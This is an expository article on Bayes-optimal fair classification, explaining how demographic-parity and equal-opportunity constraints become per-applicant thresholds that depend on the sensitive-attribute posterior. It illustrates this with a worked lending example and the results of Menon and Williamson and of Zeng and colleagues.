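# Optimal classification under group-fairness constraints and the role of the sensitive-attribute posterior

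## The prediction problem and the fairness constraints

A classifier is a rule that turns the information about a case into a yes-or-no prediction. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applicants, and courts in the United States to help decide which defendants wait for trial in jail. A classifier that makes few mistakes overall can still heavily favour one group over another, or make most of its mistakes on one group. Research on fair classification sets a limit on such differences and looks for the classifier with the least loss from mistakes within that limit, called the Bayes-optimal fair classifier. "Bayes-optimal" means the best possible for someone who knew the true distribution of the data, so this classifier serves as a benchmark for real ones, which learn from samples.

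*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) uses the example of a bank deciding on loan applications. For each applicant, the bank has inputs X, such as income and education. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default. The sensitive attribute A is a group variable such as sex or race, coded here as 0 or 1.

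The bank has to decide before it learns Y, so the most it can know about Y is the outcome probability η(x) = P(Y=1 | X=x), the share of applicants with inputs x who would repay. Statisticians call a probability that takes the observed inputs into account a posterior probability. A second posterior, the attribute posterior q(x) = P(A=1 | X=x), is the probability that an applicant with inputs x belongs to group 1. If A is sex and the inputs include a first name, q(x) is close to 0 or 1 for most people. If the inputs are only income and education, q(x) is much closer to group 1's share of all applicants. The theory treats both functions as known, although a real bank has to estimate them from past loans.

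Finally, a randomised classifier f assigns each x a probability of approval f(x), and the prediction Ŷ is drawn with that probability. An ordinary classifier is the special case in which f(x) is always 0 or 1. Random loan decisions are undesirable, but an optimal rule needs them only for applicants for whom approval and refusal contribute equally to the quantity it minimises. Randomisation is allowed for a mathematical reason. If a bank applies one classifier to a random half of its applicants and another to the rest, its error rates and approval rates are exactly midway between those of the two classifiers.

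### The rule without a fairness constraint

The bank can make two mistakes. It can approve someone who defaults (a false positive) or refuse someone who would have repaid (a false negative). Give the first mistake a cost of c and the second a cost of 1−c, with c between 0 and 1. For an applicant with inputs x, approval then costs c(1−η(x)) on average and refusal costs (1−c)η(x). Approval is the cheaper choice when

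c(1−η(x)) < (1−c)η(x).

The term cη(x) cancels from both sides and leaves η(x) > c. So the unconstrained rule approves everyone whose outcome probability exceeds c, refuses everyone below it, and can do either at exactly c. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, credit this result to Charles Elkan's 2001 work. When c = 1/2, the two mistakes carry equal weight, and the rule predicts the more likely outcome. If a default costs the bank four times as much as losing a good customer, c is 0.8, and the bank should lend only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying.

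The expected cost over all applicants is worth writing out once, because the constrained problem starts from it:

R(f) = E[(1−c)η(X)] + E[f(X)(c−η(X))].

The first term is the cost of refusing everybody, which does not depend on f. In the second term, each approval at x changes the cost by c−η(x), so approval lowers the cost when η(x) > c. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) uses the same expression with the opposite sign for pretrial detention, where c is the social cost of detaining one person, in units of violent crime prevented.

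With c = 1/2, this rule's error rate is the average over x of the smaller of η(x) and 1−η(x). This is the Bayes error, the lowest achievable error rate. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) study how much a fairness constraint raises it.

### Five fairness criteria

Each of the usual criteria picks out a set of people and requires some rate to be the same in both groups.

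- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=0). The bank approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0). Among people who would repay, the same share get a loan. These are the true positive rates.
- Predictive equality: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=0). Among people who would default, the same share get a loan. These are the false positive rates.
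- Equalized odds: equal opportunity and predictive equality both hold.
- Accuracy parity: P(Ŷ≠Y | A=1) = P(Ŷ≠Y | A=0). The bank makes mistakes at the same rate in each group, whichever kind they are.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. They point out that a bank can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and approving unqualified people in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. If the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y for every applicant), while the other four criteria all permit it.

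The strength of that second objection depends on how well Y measures the outcome of interest. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of minor drug offences, for which American police arrest black and white offenders at different rates. If Y records arrests, a "perfect" predictor reproduces the difference in policing, and so does any criterion that groups people by Y before comparing them.

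Who bears a mistake also matters. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and their co-authors framed predictive equality for pretrial detention, where a positive prediction sends someone to jail and a false positive is a person the court detains for no benefit. In lending, the formula is the same, but a false positive is a loan that goes bad, so it is much less obvious that equal false positive rates protect anybody.

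Predicting by flipping a fair coin satisfies all five criteria, because every rate in the list is then one half. The difficulty is satisfying a criterion without giving up more accuracy than necessary.

Requiring exactly equal rates can greatly reduce accuracy, so most of the theory allows a gap between them. The gap G(f) is the rate in group 1 minus the rate in group 0, and the constraint is |G(f)| ≤ δ, where the tolerance δ is the largest gap allowed. If the bank approves 46% of group 1 and 52% of group 0, the gap is −0.06, which satisfies the constraint at δ = 0.10 but not at δ = 0.05. Equalized odds has two gaps, and both must be at most δ in absolute value. Some papers use the ratio of the two rates instead, following the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Yang and colleagues cover both the difference and the ratio.

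### Classifiers with and without the attribute

An attribute-aware classifier receives A as an input when it predicts, and can use the sharper probability η(x,a) = P(Y=1 | X=x, A=a). An attribute-blind classifier receives only X. The bank may never have asked for the attribute, or the law may restrict its use. Blindness concerns the moment of prediction; the training data usually still include A, because without it nobody could measure the gap. The outcome probability for the blind case is an average of the two aware ones, with the attribute posterior as the weight:

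η(x) = q(x)η(x,1) + (1−q(x))η(x,0).

This averaging can hurt people. Women are usually less likely than men with similar criminal records to become violent later, so a score that leaves out sex tends to overstate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin, among other jurisdictions, adopted sex-specific risk tools for this reason. The longer journal version, also titled *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), divides fairness definitions into those that limit disparities between groups and those that limit the influence of protected traits. All five criteria above are of the first kind and blindness is of the second, so a blind classifier under a gap constraint has to satisfy one of each.

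Blindness does not remove the gap. Under the unconstrained rule the approval rate in group a is

P(η(X) > c | A=a).

The classifier does not use the attribute to decide whether an applicant passes. The attribute only determines which group's pass rate the applicant counts toward. If outcome probabilities are distributed differently in the two groups, different shares will usually lie above c. Hardt and colleagues attribute the failure of "fairness through unawareness" to redundant encodings, meaning that other inputs predict the attribute. Even weak predictors can produce a gap, because a blind classifier is certain to have no demographic-parity gap only if X carries no information about A, so that q(x) is the same for everyone. For equal opportunity, the corresponding quantity is r(x) = P(A=1 | X=x, Y=1), the attribute posterior among people who would repay.

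Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the effect using data on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, using every available feature except race, and set a single threshold for everyone so that 30% of defendants would be detained. This rule detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Adding race to the model did not improve its predictions. The gap came from the other features, partly because black defendants in the county were more likely to have prior arrests, which strongly predict new ones.

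A single threshold can produce different approval rates for two groups even when their average risk is the same. Suppose 70% of applicants in each group repay. In group 0, every applicant has a 70% chance of repaying. In group 1, half have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance. With a threshold of 80%, the bank approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Among applicants who would have repaid, 64% of group 1 get a loan and none of group 0 do. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and their co-authors make the same point with two simulated populations that have equal average risk, one of which has more high-risk people.

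Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A rate depends on everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, so it reveals little about where the threshold is. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that unequal error rates are a poor test for discrimination, and that it is often better to apply one threshold to everyone, using the best available estimate of risk. The arithmetic seems to me beyond dispute, but it does not determine whether a court or a bank should accept unequal error rates.

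### A price on the gap

A bank that does not accept it has a constrained problem: minimise R(f) subject to |G(f)| ≤ δ. Tackling this directly is awkward, because whether the bank can afford one more approval in group 1 depends on all its other approvals. The usual device, a Lagrange multiplier, swaps the limit for a price. The bank may have any gap it likes but pays λ per unit of gap, and it minimises the total

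R(f) + λG(f).

Suppose the unconstrained rule's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for group 1, and the tolerance is 5 points. At λ = 0 the gap carries no penalty, so the bank keeps the unconstrained rule. At λ = 0.1, a classifier that narrows the gap to 5 points reduces the penalty by 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, and it beats the unconstrained rule if it adds less than that to the expected cost of mistakes. Raising λ narrows the gap, and the bank wants the smallest λ that brings the gap within tolerance. If the unconstrained rule is already within tolerance, that λ is zero and the constraint changes nothing.

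The multiplier λ can also be negative. If the unconstrained rule favours group 0, G(f) is below zero, and only a negative λ penalises the gap. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, explain why λ can take either sign by splitting the limit on the absolute gap into an upper and a lower limit. Each limit has its own non-negative multiplier, and λ is the difference between the two multipliers.

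Replacing a limit on the gap with a penalty does not work in every optimisation problem, but it works here because the cost R(f) and the gap G(f) are both averages, over applicants, of f(x) times something the bank cannot change, plus a constant. Choosing at random between two classifiers therefore gives every combination of cost and gap on the straight line between them. This makes the lowest cost attainable at each gap a convex curve, whereas a penalty would miss some points on a non-convex one. The penalty λ measures how steep the curve is, which is roughly how much the lowest cost rises when the tolerance is tightened by one more unit. Because R(f) and G(f) are averages, the total to be minimised also splits into a separate piece for each x, which turns a limit on two groups into a shifted threshold for each individual.

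### How the theory developed

Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that, for exact equal opportunity or equalized odds, an optimal classifier needs only the group label and the best estimate of the outcome, so a bank can train its model as usual and correct the decisions afterwards. A year later, Corbett-Davies and colleagues treated fair classification as constrained optimisation and proved that a separate threshold for each group is optimal under demographic parity and under predictive equality, again with the group known. *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2018; preprint 2017) allowed approximate constraints and classifiers that do not receive A, and showed that without A the threshold varies from person to person with the attribute posterior. Zeng and colleagues (2024, replacing a 2022 manuscript) characterised the optimal classifier for any gap that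 is linear in f, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test at a fixed rate of false alarms. In 2025, Yang and colleagues extended Menon and Williamson's framework to several sensitive attributes at once and to accuracy parity. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derived the attribute-blind rule for more than two outcome classes. Sharma and colleagues have since shown how to estimate the best attainable trade-off between error and gap from outcome probabilities and group labels alone, without the inputs X.

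## How a group constraint becomes a rule for each individual

A limit on the gap between two groups applies to thousands of decisions together, but a bank decides on one applicant at a time. The bank can turn the limit into a rule for each applicant by calculating how an approval would change the error rate and the gap, then weighing the two effects using the weight λ.

In an example small enough to check by hand, half of a bank's applicants belong to group 1 and half to group 0. The bank does not see which group an applicant belongs to. It can distinguish only four types of applicant from the inputs, each a quarter of the total.

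| Type | Outcome probability η | Attribute posterior q |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| T2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| T3 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| T4 | 0.20 | 0.3 |

For example, 56% of T2 applicants would repay and 70% belong to group 1. Both kinds of mistake are weighted equally, so c = 1/2 and the unconstrained rule approves T1 and T2.

### What an approval does to the error rate

At c = 1/2 the error rate is twice the expected cost R(f), so doubling the earlier expression for R(f) gives

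P(Ŷ≠Y) = P(Y=1) + E[(1−2η(X))f(X)].

The constant P(Y=1), the error rate of refusing everybody, is 0.5025 in the example. Approving the T1 applicants changes the error rate by (1−1.6)/4 = −0.15, and approving T2 changes it by −0.03. Approving T3 would add 0.025 and approving T4 would add 0.15. The unconstrained rule therefore approves only T1 and T2, and its error rate is 0.5025 − 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.3225.

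From here on, λ is a price in error rate, so for the same rule it is twice the multiplier that goes with R(f).

### What an approval does to the gap

Group 1's approval rate is an average of f(X) over the members of group 1, whereas the error rate is an average over everybody. Before the bank can add them up, it needs both as averages over the same people. Bayes' rule does the conversion:

P(X=x | A=1) = P(X=x) · q(x)/P(A=1).

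(For continuous inputs, read the probabilities of x as densities.) The ratio q(x)/P(A=1) measures how over-represented the inputs x are in group 1. For T1 it is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so T1 applicants, who are 25% of all applicants, are 40% of group 1. With this ratio as a weight, each group's approval rate becomes an average over all applicants:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) = E[f(X) · q(X)/P(A=1)],

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = E[f(X) · (1−q(X))/P(A=0)].

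Subtracting the second line from the first gives the demographic-parity gap, G(f) = E[w(X)f(X)], where

w(x) = q(x)/P(A=1) − (1−q(x))/P(A=0) = (q(x) − P(A=1)) / (P(A=1)P(A=0)).

The fairness constraint brings the attribute posterior into the rule through the function w, the fairness weight. A blind classifier treats everyone with inputs x alike, so approving them raises each group's approval rate by the share of that group with those inputs. T1 applicants are 40% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. If the bank approves them, the gap grows by 30 percentage points, which is w(T1)/4 = 1.2/4.

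The sign of w(x) depends on whether q(x) is above or below P(A=1), the group's share of all applicants. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as the posterior's deviation from this base rate, which is 1/2 only when the groups are equally common. Suppose group 1 is 10% of applicants. Someone with q(x) = 0.3 probably belongs to group 0, but people with those inputs are three times as common in group 1 as among applicants in general. Approving them therefore widens a gap that favours group 1, and their weight is (0.3−0.1)/0.09 = 2.2. The weight can range from −1/P(A=0), which is about −1.1 here, to 1/P(A=1), which is 10, because one approval changes a small group's approval rate much more than a large group's.

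Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, interpret such a weight as a classifier of the applicant's group. Its sign gives the guess that minimizes the sum of the two groups' error rates, and its size reflects how confident the guess is. Their interpretation is for equal opportunity, where the guess concerns only people with a positive outcome, but it also holds for demographic parity. If an applicant's inputs reveal nothing about their group, w(x) = 0 and no demographic-parity constraint moves their threshold.

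Papers that set up the constraint differently get the same weight up to a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues compare each group's rate with the population's rate, and their correction for group a is 1 − P(A=a | X=x)/P(A=a). With two groups, the gap between group 1 and the population is P(A=0) times the gap between the groups, so only the sizes of the tolerance and the multiplier change.

### One decision at each x

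The error rate and the gap are now both averages of f(X) times something fixed, and the penalised total is a single average:

P(Ŷ≠Y) + λG(f) = P(Y=1) + E[(1 − 2η(X) + λw(X)) f(X)].

The decision f(x) for one set of inputs appears in only one place in this average, and the bank may choose it without regard to the decision for any other inputs. It can therefore minimise the whole by minimising each piece. Where the bracket is negative, approval lowers the total and the bank sets f(x) = 1. Where the bracket is positive, it sets f(x) = 0. Rearranging, the bank approves when

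η(x) > 1/2 + λw(x)/2.

If λ is positive, the threshold rises for applicants whose inputs are typical of group 1 and falls for those whose inputs are typical of group 0, in proportion to w(x). A negative λ does the opposite. If the two types of error are weighted unequally and λ is measured in units of R(f), the rule is η(x) > c + λw(x). If the attribute were one of the inputs, q would be 0 or 1 for everyone and the threshold would take two values, one for each group.

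Decisions about different applicants are still linked through a single number, λ, because how far the bank must raise it to bring the gap within tolerance depends on the entire population. Once the bank has λ, it needs only η(x), q(x) and the base rate to decide on a particular applicant.

In the example, w(x) = 4q(x) − 2, so the threshold is 0.5 + λ(2q(x)−1).

| Type | η | w | Threshold at λ=0 | Threshold at λ=0.1 | Threshold at λ=0.2 |
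|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.50, approve | 0.56, approve | 0.62, approve |
| T2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.50, approve | 0.54, approve | 0.58, refuse |
| T3 | 0.45 | −1.2 | 0.50, refuse | 0.44, approve | 0.38, approve |
| T4 | 0.20 | −0.8 | 0.50, refuse | 0.46, refuse | 0.42, refuse |

We can check the gaps directly. T1 to T4 make up 40%, 35%, 10% and 15% of group 1, and 10%, 15%, 40% and 35% of group 0. The bank's error rate is 1−η on a type it approves and η on a type it refuses.

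| λ | Approved | Group 1's rate | Group 0's rate | Gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T1, T2 | 0.40+0.35 = 0.75 | 0.10+0.15 = 0.25 | 0.50 | (0.20+0.44+0.45+0.20)/4 = 0.3225 |
| 0.1 | T1, T2, T3 | 0.40+0.35+0.10 = 0.85 | 0.10+0.15+0.40 = 0.65 | 0.20 | (0.20+0.44+0.55+0.20)/4 = 0.3475 |
| 0.2 | T1, T3 | 0.40+0.10 = 0.50 | 0.10+0.40 = 0.50 | 0 | (0.20+0.56+0.55+0.20)/4 = 0.3775 |

The bank approves T3 before it refuses T2 because approving T3 adds less error per unit of gap removed. Approving T3 adds 0.025 to the error rate and reduces the gap by 0.30, a ratio of 0.083. Refusing T2 adds 0.03 and reduces the gap by only 0.20, a ratio of 0.15. The ratio would be 0.50 for refusing T1 and 0.75 for approving T4. At any given λ, the optimal rule makes every change whose ratio is below λ and none whose ratio is above it.

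At λ = 0.2 the rates are equal. The bank now refuses people with a 56% chance of repaying and approves people with a 45% chance, regardless of their actual group.

### The Neyman–Pearson route

Zeng and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma on statistical tests to prove that no other policy can equalise the rates with less error. Rejecting a hypothesis for a given dataset adds to both the test's power and its rate of false alarms, and the best test rejects wherever the ratio of power to false alarms is high enough. In the fair classification problem, an approval takes the place of a rejection, the gain in accuracy 2η(x)−1 takes the place of power, and w(x) takes the place of false alarms. They need a generalised version of the lemma because w(x), unlike a probability, can be negative.

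The core of the argument is short. Let f* be the threshold rule for some λ ≥ 0 and let g be any other classifier, randomised or not. For every x,

(f*(x) − g(x)) (2η(x) − 1 − λw(x)) ≥ 0,

because f* is 1 wherever the second factor is positive, so the first factor cannot be negative there, and f* is 0 wherever the second factor is negative, so the first factor cannot be positive. Averaging over applicants and moving the λ term to the other side gives

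error(g) − error(f*) ≥ λ(G(f*) − G(g)).

If g has a gap no larger than that of f*, the right-hand side is at least zero, so g makes at least as many mistakes as f*. Each threshold rule with λ ≥ 0 is therefore the most accurate classifier among those whose gap is no larger than its own.

In the example, there are sixteen ways to approve or refuse each type, and four of them have a gap of exactly zero. Approving everyone has an error rate of 0.4975, approving no one 0.5025, and approving only T2 and T4 0.6225. Approving only T1 and T3 has the lowest error rate of the four, 0.3775, and by the inequality, randomising cannot achieve a lower one.

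Menon and Williamson derive the result using a Lagrangian. When there are finitely many types of applicant, the constrained problem is a linear program: its objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, which are the values f(x) for each type. Strong duality for linear programs then guarantees that for some λ the penalised problem has the same optimal value. Menon and Williamson warn that duality is subtler with infinitely many types. The Neyman–Pearson inequality works for continuous inputs without a duality theorem, but it shows only that a threshold rule is optimal for the gap it has. A separate argument about how the gap changes with λ is needed to show that some threshold rule meets a given tolerance.

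### Applicants exactly on the threshold

Suppose the bank in the example sets a tolerance of 0.10. Approving T1, T2 and T3 leaves a gap of 0.20, which is too large, while approving only T1 and T3 reduces the gap to zero, which is more than the bank needs. The rule switches from the first to the second at λ = 0.15, where T2's threshold, 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.56, equals its outcome probability. Approving a T2 applicant then adds the same amount to the penalised total as refusing one. If the bank approves half of the T2 applicants at random, the gap is 0.10 and the error rate is 0.3625, midway between the error rates of the two rules.

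At λ = 0.15, approving all, half or none of the T2 applicants gives the same penalised total, so the total alone does not determine this choice. Hou and Zhang's version of the theorem adds the condition that, when λ is not zero, the bank must randomise among tied applicants so that the size of the gap equals the tolerance.

Ties can be much more widespread than this. Menon and Williamson describe an extreme case in which the outcome probability and the attribute posterior are the same function. With equally common groups and q(x) = η(x) for everyone, the rule is to approve when

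η(x) > 0.5 + λ(2η(x)−1).

For λ below 1/2, this is the unconstrained rule. For λ above 1/2, the rule reverses, and the bank approves exactly the applicants who are more likely to default than to repay. At λ = 1/2, every applicant is on their threshold, so every classifier minimises the penalised total. The bank can reach intermediate gaps only at this value of λ, by choosing which of the tied applicants to approve.

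In their main results, Zeng and colleagues avoid ties by assuming that η(X) and w(X) each have a probability density. This excludes an example with four types, but not Menon and Williamson's case, in which both functions can have densities while everybody ties. Ruling out ties requires assuming that η(x) equals the fair threshold with probability zero, as Hou and Zhang do when they turn from the theorem to an algorithm. Exact ties should be rare in real data, but near-ties are common if the inputs that predict repayment also predict group membership. A small change in λ then reverses many decisions.

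### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity limits the gap in true positive rates, so the bank has to compare approval rates among people who would repay. The expression for the error rate stays the same. For the gap, Bayes' rule now has to pick out the members of group 1 who would repay:

P(X=x | A=1, Y=1) = P(X=x) · P(A=1, Y=1 | X=x)/P(A=1, Y=1).

The probability that an applicant with inputs x both would repay and belongs to group 1 is η(x)r(x), where r(x) is the attribute posterior among positives. The same calculation for group 0 has 1−r(x) in place of r(x), and the fairness weight for equal opportunity is

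w(x) = η(x) [ r(x)/P(A=1, Y=1) − (1−r(x))/P(A=0, Y=1) ].

The bank again approves when 2η(x) − 1 exceeds λw(x). Both sides now contain η(x), and collecting the terms gives

η(x) [ 2 − λ( r(x)/P(A=1, Y=1) − (1−r(x))/P(A=0, Y=1) ) ] > 1.

When the constraint is on the gap in true positive rates, the bank multiplies the outcome probability η(x) by a factor and compares the result with a fixed number, whereas under demographic parity it adds a correction to the threshold. A loan to someone who will default doesn't change either group's true positive rate. Approving an applicant with inputs x therefore affects the gap only with probability η(x), so the fairness weight is proportional to η(x).

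The difference is largest for applicants who are unlikely to repay. Under demographic parity, a large enough λ pushes some thresholds below zero (T3's reaches zero at λ = 0.83), and the bank then approves people who are certain to default because their approvals count toward group 0's rate. Under equal opportunity, the bank never approves people who are certain to default, because multiplying a repayment probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero. Under both criteria, the bank can end up refusing people who are certain to repay.

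To apply the rule to the four types, the bank needs r(x) = q(x)η(x,1)/η(x), which q(x) and η(x) alone do not determine because it also depends on η(x,1). If both groups repay at the same rate within each type, then r = q, and the joint probabilities are P(A=1, Y=1) = 0.2955 and P(A=0, Y=1) = 0.207.

| Type | w, demographic parity | w, equal opportunity | Decision changes at λ, demographic parity | Decision changes at λ, equal opportunity |
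|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| T2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| T3 | −1.20 | −1.43 | 0.083 | 0.070 |
| T4 | −0.80 | −0.47 | 0.75 | 1.27 |

Only one in five T4 applicants would repay, so T4's weight falls by two fifths and the bank now needs a much larger λ before it approves them. T2's weight also falls, partly because group 1 makes up 59% of the people who would repay, compared with 50% of all applicants, so a posterior of 0.7 is closer to the base rate that matters for this criterion. At λ = 0.2, the bank refuses T2 applicants under demographic parity but approves them under equal opportunity. The true positive rates under equal opportunity are then 95% in group 1 and 83% in group 0, compared with 87% and 40% under the unconstrained rule.

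### Menon and Williamson's propositions

These two rules restate, in different notation, Propositions 3 and 4 of Menon and Williamson, who treat the bank's decision as a guess at the applicant's group, with approval meaning "group 1". The gap between the groups' approval rates equals one minus the sum of this guess's two error rates, so if the approval rates are equal, the guess is no better than a coin flip. Under the unconstrained rule in the example, the guess is wrong for 25% of each group, and the gap is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.50. Because a fair classifier is bad at guessing the group, Menon and Williamson minimise the cost of mistakes about Y minus a multiple of the cost of mistakes about A.

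Write λ′ for their multiplier. In Proposition 3, which covers demographic parity, the optimal classifier approves when

η(x) − c − λ′(q(x) − c̄) > 0.

In Proposition 4, which covers equal opportunity, it approves when

(1 − λ′(r(x) − c̄)/P(Y=1)) η(x) − c > 0.

They write η_DP for q and η_EO for r. The new symbol c̄ is the cost that they attach to one of the two mistakes about the group, as c does for mistakes about repayment. With c = 1/2 and a limit on the difference between approval rates, Proposition 3 becomes the rule above when

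c̄ = P(A=1) and λ′ = λ/(2P(A=1)P(A=0)).

For equal opportunity, the same substitutions work if P(A=1 | Y=1) and P(A=0 | Y=1) replace the shares among all applicants. In the example, λ′ is 2λ.

When the constraint limits the difference in rates, the correct value of c̄ in the propositions is the base rate, because they use the ordinary cost, in which a larger group counts for more. Menon and Williamson give 1/2 for the same constraint, but with a balanced cost that weights both groups equally whatever their size. If group 1 is 10% of applicants, someone who used 1/2 in Proposition 3 would conclude that approving an applicant with q(x) = 0.3 narrows the gap, when it actually widens it.

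Other values of c̄ correspond to limits on the ratio of the rates. Suppose that group 0's approval rate must be at least 80% of group 1's and the groups are equally common. Then c̄ is 1/1.8, or about 0.556. An applicant with q(x) = 0.53 is slightly more likely to be in group 1, so approving them slightly widens the difference between the rates, but it still helps satisfy the limit on the ratio.

Song and colleagues restate both propositions in a single form. The equal-opportunity correction becomes the deviation of r(x) from its base rate, times η(x)/P(Y=1). They restrict the multiplier to non-negative values, so their version covers only the case in which the unconstrained rule favours group 1. A bank whose rule favours group 0 has to swap the group labels.

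### Other criteria

Little in the derivation is specific to these two criteria. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) carries out the Bayes'-rule step for any approval rate among people who satisfy some condition, as long as the condition does not involve the classifier's decision. Each such rate is the average over all applicants of f(X) times the weight P(condition | X)/P(condition). For predictive equality, the condition is belonging to a given group and defaulting, so the weight is proportional to 1−η(x), and the bank's correction multiplies the probability of default instead of the probability of repayment.

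The proviso excludes predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to have the same default rate in each group. This rate is conditioned on approval, so f appears in both its numerator and its denominator. The gap between two groups' rates is therefore not an average of f(X) times a fixed weight, and the effect of one more approval on the gap depends on which other applicants the bank has approved.

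Celis and colleagues get around this by limiting each group's rate separately. "At most 10% of approved applicants in group 1 default" is a statement about a quotient, but multiplying out the denominator turns it into

P(Ŷ=1, Y=0, A=1) ≤ 0.1 · P(Ŷ=1, A=1),

which is linear in f. With such limits in place of a gap, there is again an optimal threshold for each x. The bank does not know in advance which limits to set, so the algorithm tries a series of ranges for the two rates and keeps the most accurate of the resulting classifiers. To keep the smaller rate at no less than 80% of the larger, with a slack of 0.01, it solves at most 80 such problems.

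## Group-specific thresholds when the classifier sees the attribute

Suppose the bank records each applicant's group and may use it when deciding. The derivation is the same as before, with the pair (x,a) in place of x. The attribute posterior is now the probability of belonging to group 1 given the inputs and the group, which is 1 for every member of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. The fairness weight for demographic parity therefore takes only two values, 1/P(A=1) in group 1 and −1/P(A=0) in group 0. Because the inputs no longer affect the weight, everyone in a group has the same threshold. The bank approves when

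η(x,1) > 1/2 + λ/(2P(A=1)) in group 1,

η(x,0) > 1/2 − λ/(2P(A=0)) in group 0.

Song and colleagues present the blind and aware rules side by side. The aware rule differs only in using η(x,a) instead of η(x) and the known group instead of the posterior.

Under equal opportunity, r(x) also becomes 1 or 0. The weight is now η(x,1)/P(A=1,Y=1) in group 1 and −η(x,0)/P(A=0,Y=1) in group 0, so it still varies from person to person. But it varies only in proportion to the outcome probability, and solving the inequality for η again gives one constant per group:

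η(x,1) > 1/(2 − λ/P(A=1,Y=1)) in group 1,

η(x,0) > 1/(2 + λ/P(A=0,Y=1)) in group 0.

(The first fraction would turn negative if λ exceeded 2P(A=1,Y=1), but the bank never needs to go that far. At half that value group 1's threshold is already 1.)

Zeng and colleagues call a gap "bilinear" if its weight is a linear function of η(x,a) within each group, and they prove that every bilinear gap leads to group thresholds. The predictive equality gap is also bilinear, and group 1's threshold under it is (P(A=1,Y=0)+λ)/(2P(A=1,Y=0)+λ). Their corollary for demographic parity gives the shift as λ/P(A=1), omitting the 2 that appears in the theorem it follows from.

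### Group size

Under demographic parity, each group's threshold moves by λ/2 divided by the group's share of applicants, so the smaller group's threshold moves further. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are in group 1, the rest are in group 0, and the unconstrained rule favours group 1, then at λ = 0.02 the bank requires a 60% chance of repayment from group 1 and 48.9% from group 0.

Refusing one more member of group 1 lowers that group's approval rate by one percentage point, while approving one more member of group 0 raises its rate by only 0.11 points. A decision in group 1 can therefore be worth making even if it adds more expected mistakes. Refusing someone with a 60% chance of repaying adds 0.2 expected mistakes, and approving someone with a 48.9% chance adds 0.022. Each adds 0.2 expected mistakes per percentage point by which it narrows the gap. If the bank moved both thresholds by the same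 distance, it would add more mistakes per point in the larger group, and it could reduce the total by moving the small group's threshold further and the large group's less. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives the same reason, that smaller shifts keep accuracy higher.

The two shifts cancel when each is weighted by its group's share, so the average threshold over all applicants stays at 1/2. Many pairs of thresholds equalise the approval rates. For example, the bank could approve the top 30% of each group, or the top 60%. If there are no ties, the most accurate of these pairs is the one whose weighted average is 1/2.

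For equal opportunity, the relevant group size is the number of members who would repay. The reciprocals of the thresholds average 2 when weighted by each group's share of all applicants who would repay. A group that makes up half of all applicants can still have its threshold move further because fewer of its members would repay.

### Order within each group

With one threshold per group, the bank never refuses an applicant while approving someone from the same group who is less likely to repay. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call this property rational ordering. Under demographic parity, it follows from an exchange argument. If the bank refused someone with a 70% chance of repaying and approved someone from the same group with a 55% chance, switching the two decisions would leave the group's approval rate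 unchanged and reduce the expected number of mistakes by 0.3. A bank that cannot see group membership cannot make this exchange reliably, because it does not know whether the two applicants belong to the same group, and its optimal rule can violate rational ordering.

Under equal opportunity, exchanging the two applicants also changes the group's true positive rate, because the applicant with the 70% chance adds more to it than the other one did. The rule still accepts applicants within a group in order of η(x,a), because it compares η(x,a) with a constant. Under predictive parity, however, group thresholds can fail to be optimal even when the bank sees A.

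Lipton and colleagues also want the intervention not to harm the disadvantaged group. When λ is positive, group 0's threshold can only fall, so everyone in group 0 whom the unconstrained aware rule approved is still approved, and all the new refusals are in group 1.

Group-specific thresholds do not preserve the order of risk between groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a court that detains black defendants with at least a 20% risk of violent crime and white defendants with at least a 10% risk. The court would detain a white defendant with a 15% risk but release a black defendant with the same risk. They think this conflicts with another idea of equality, that a court should hold everyone to the same standard regardless of race.

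### Where the result comes from

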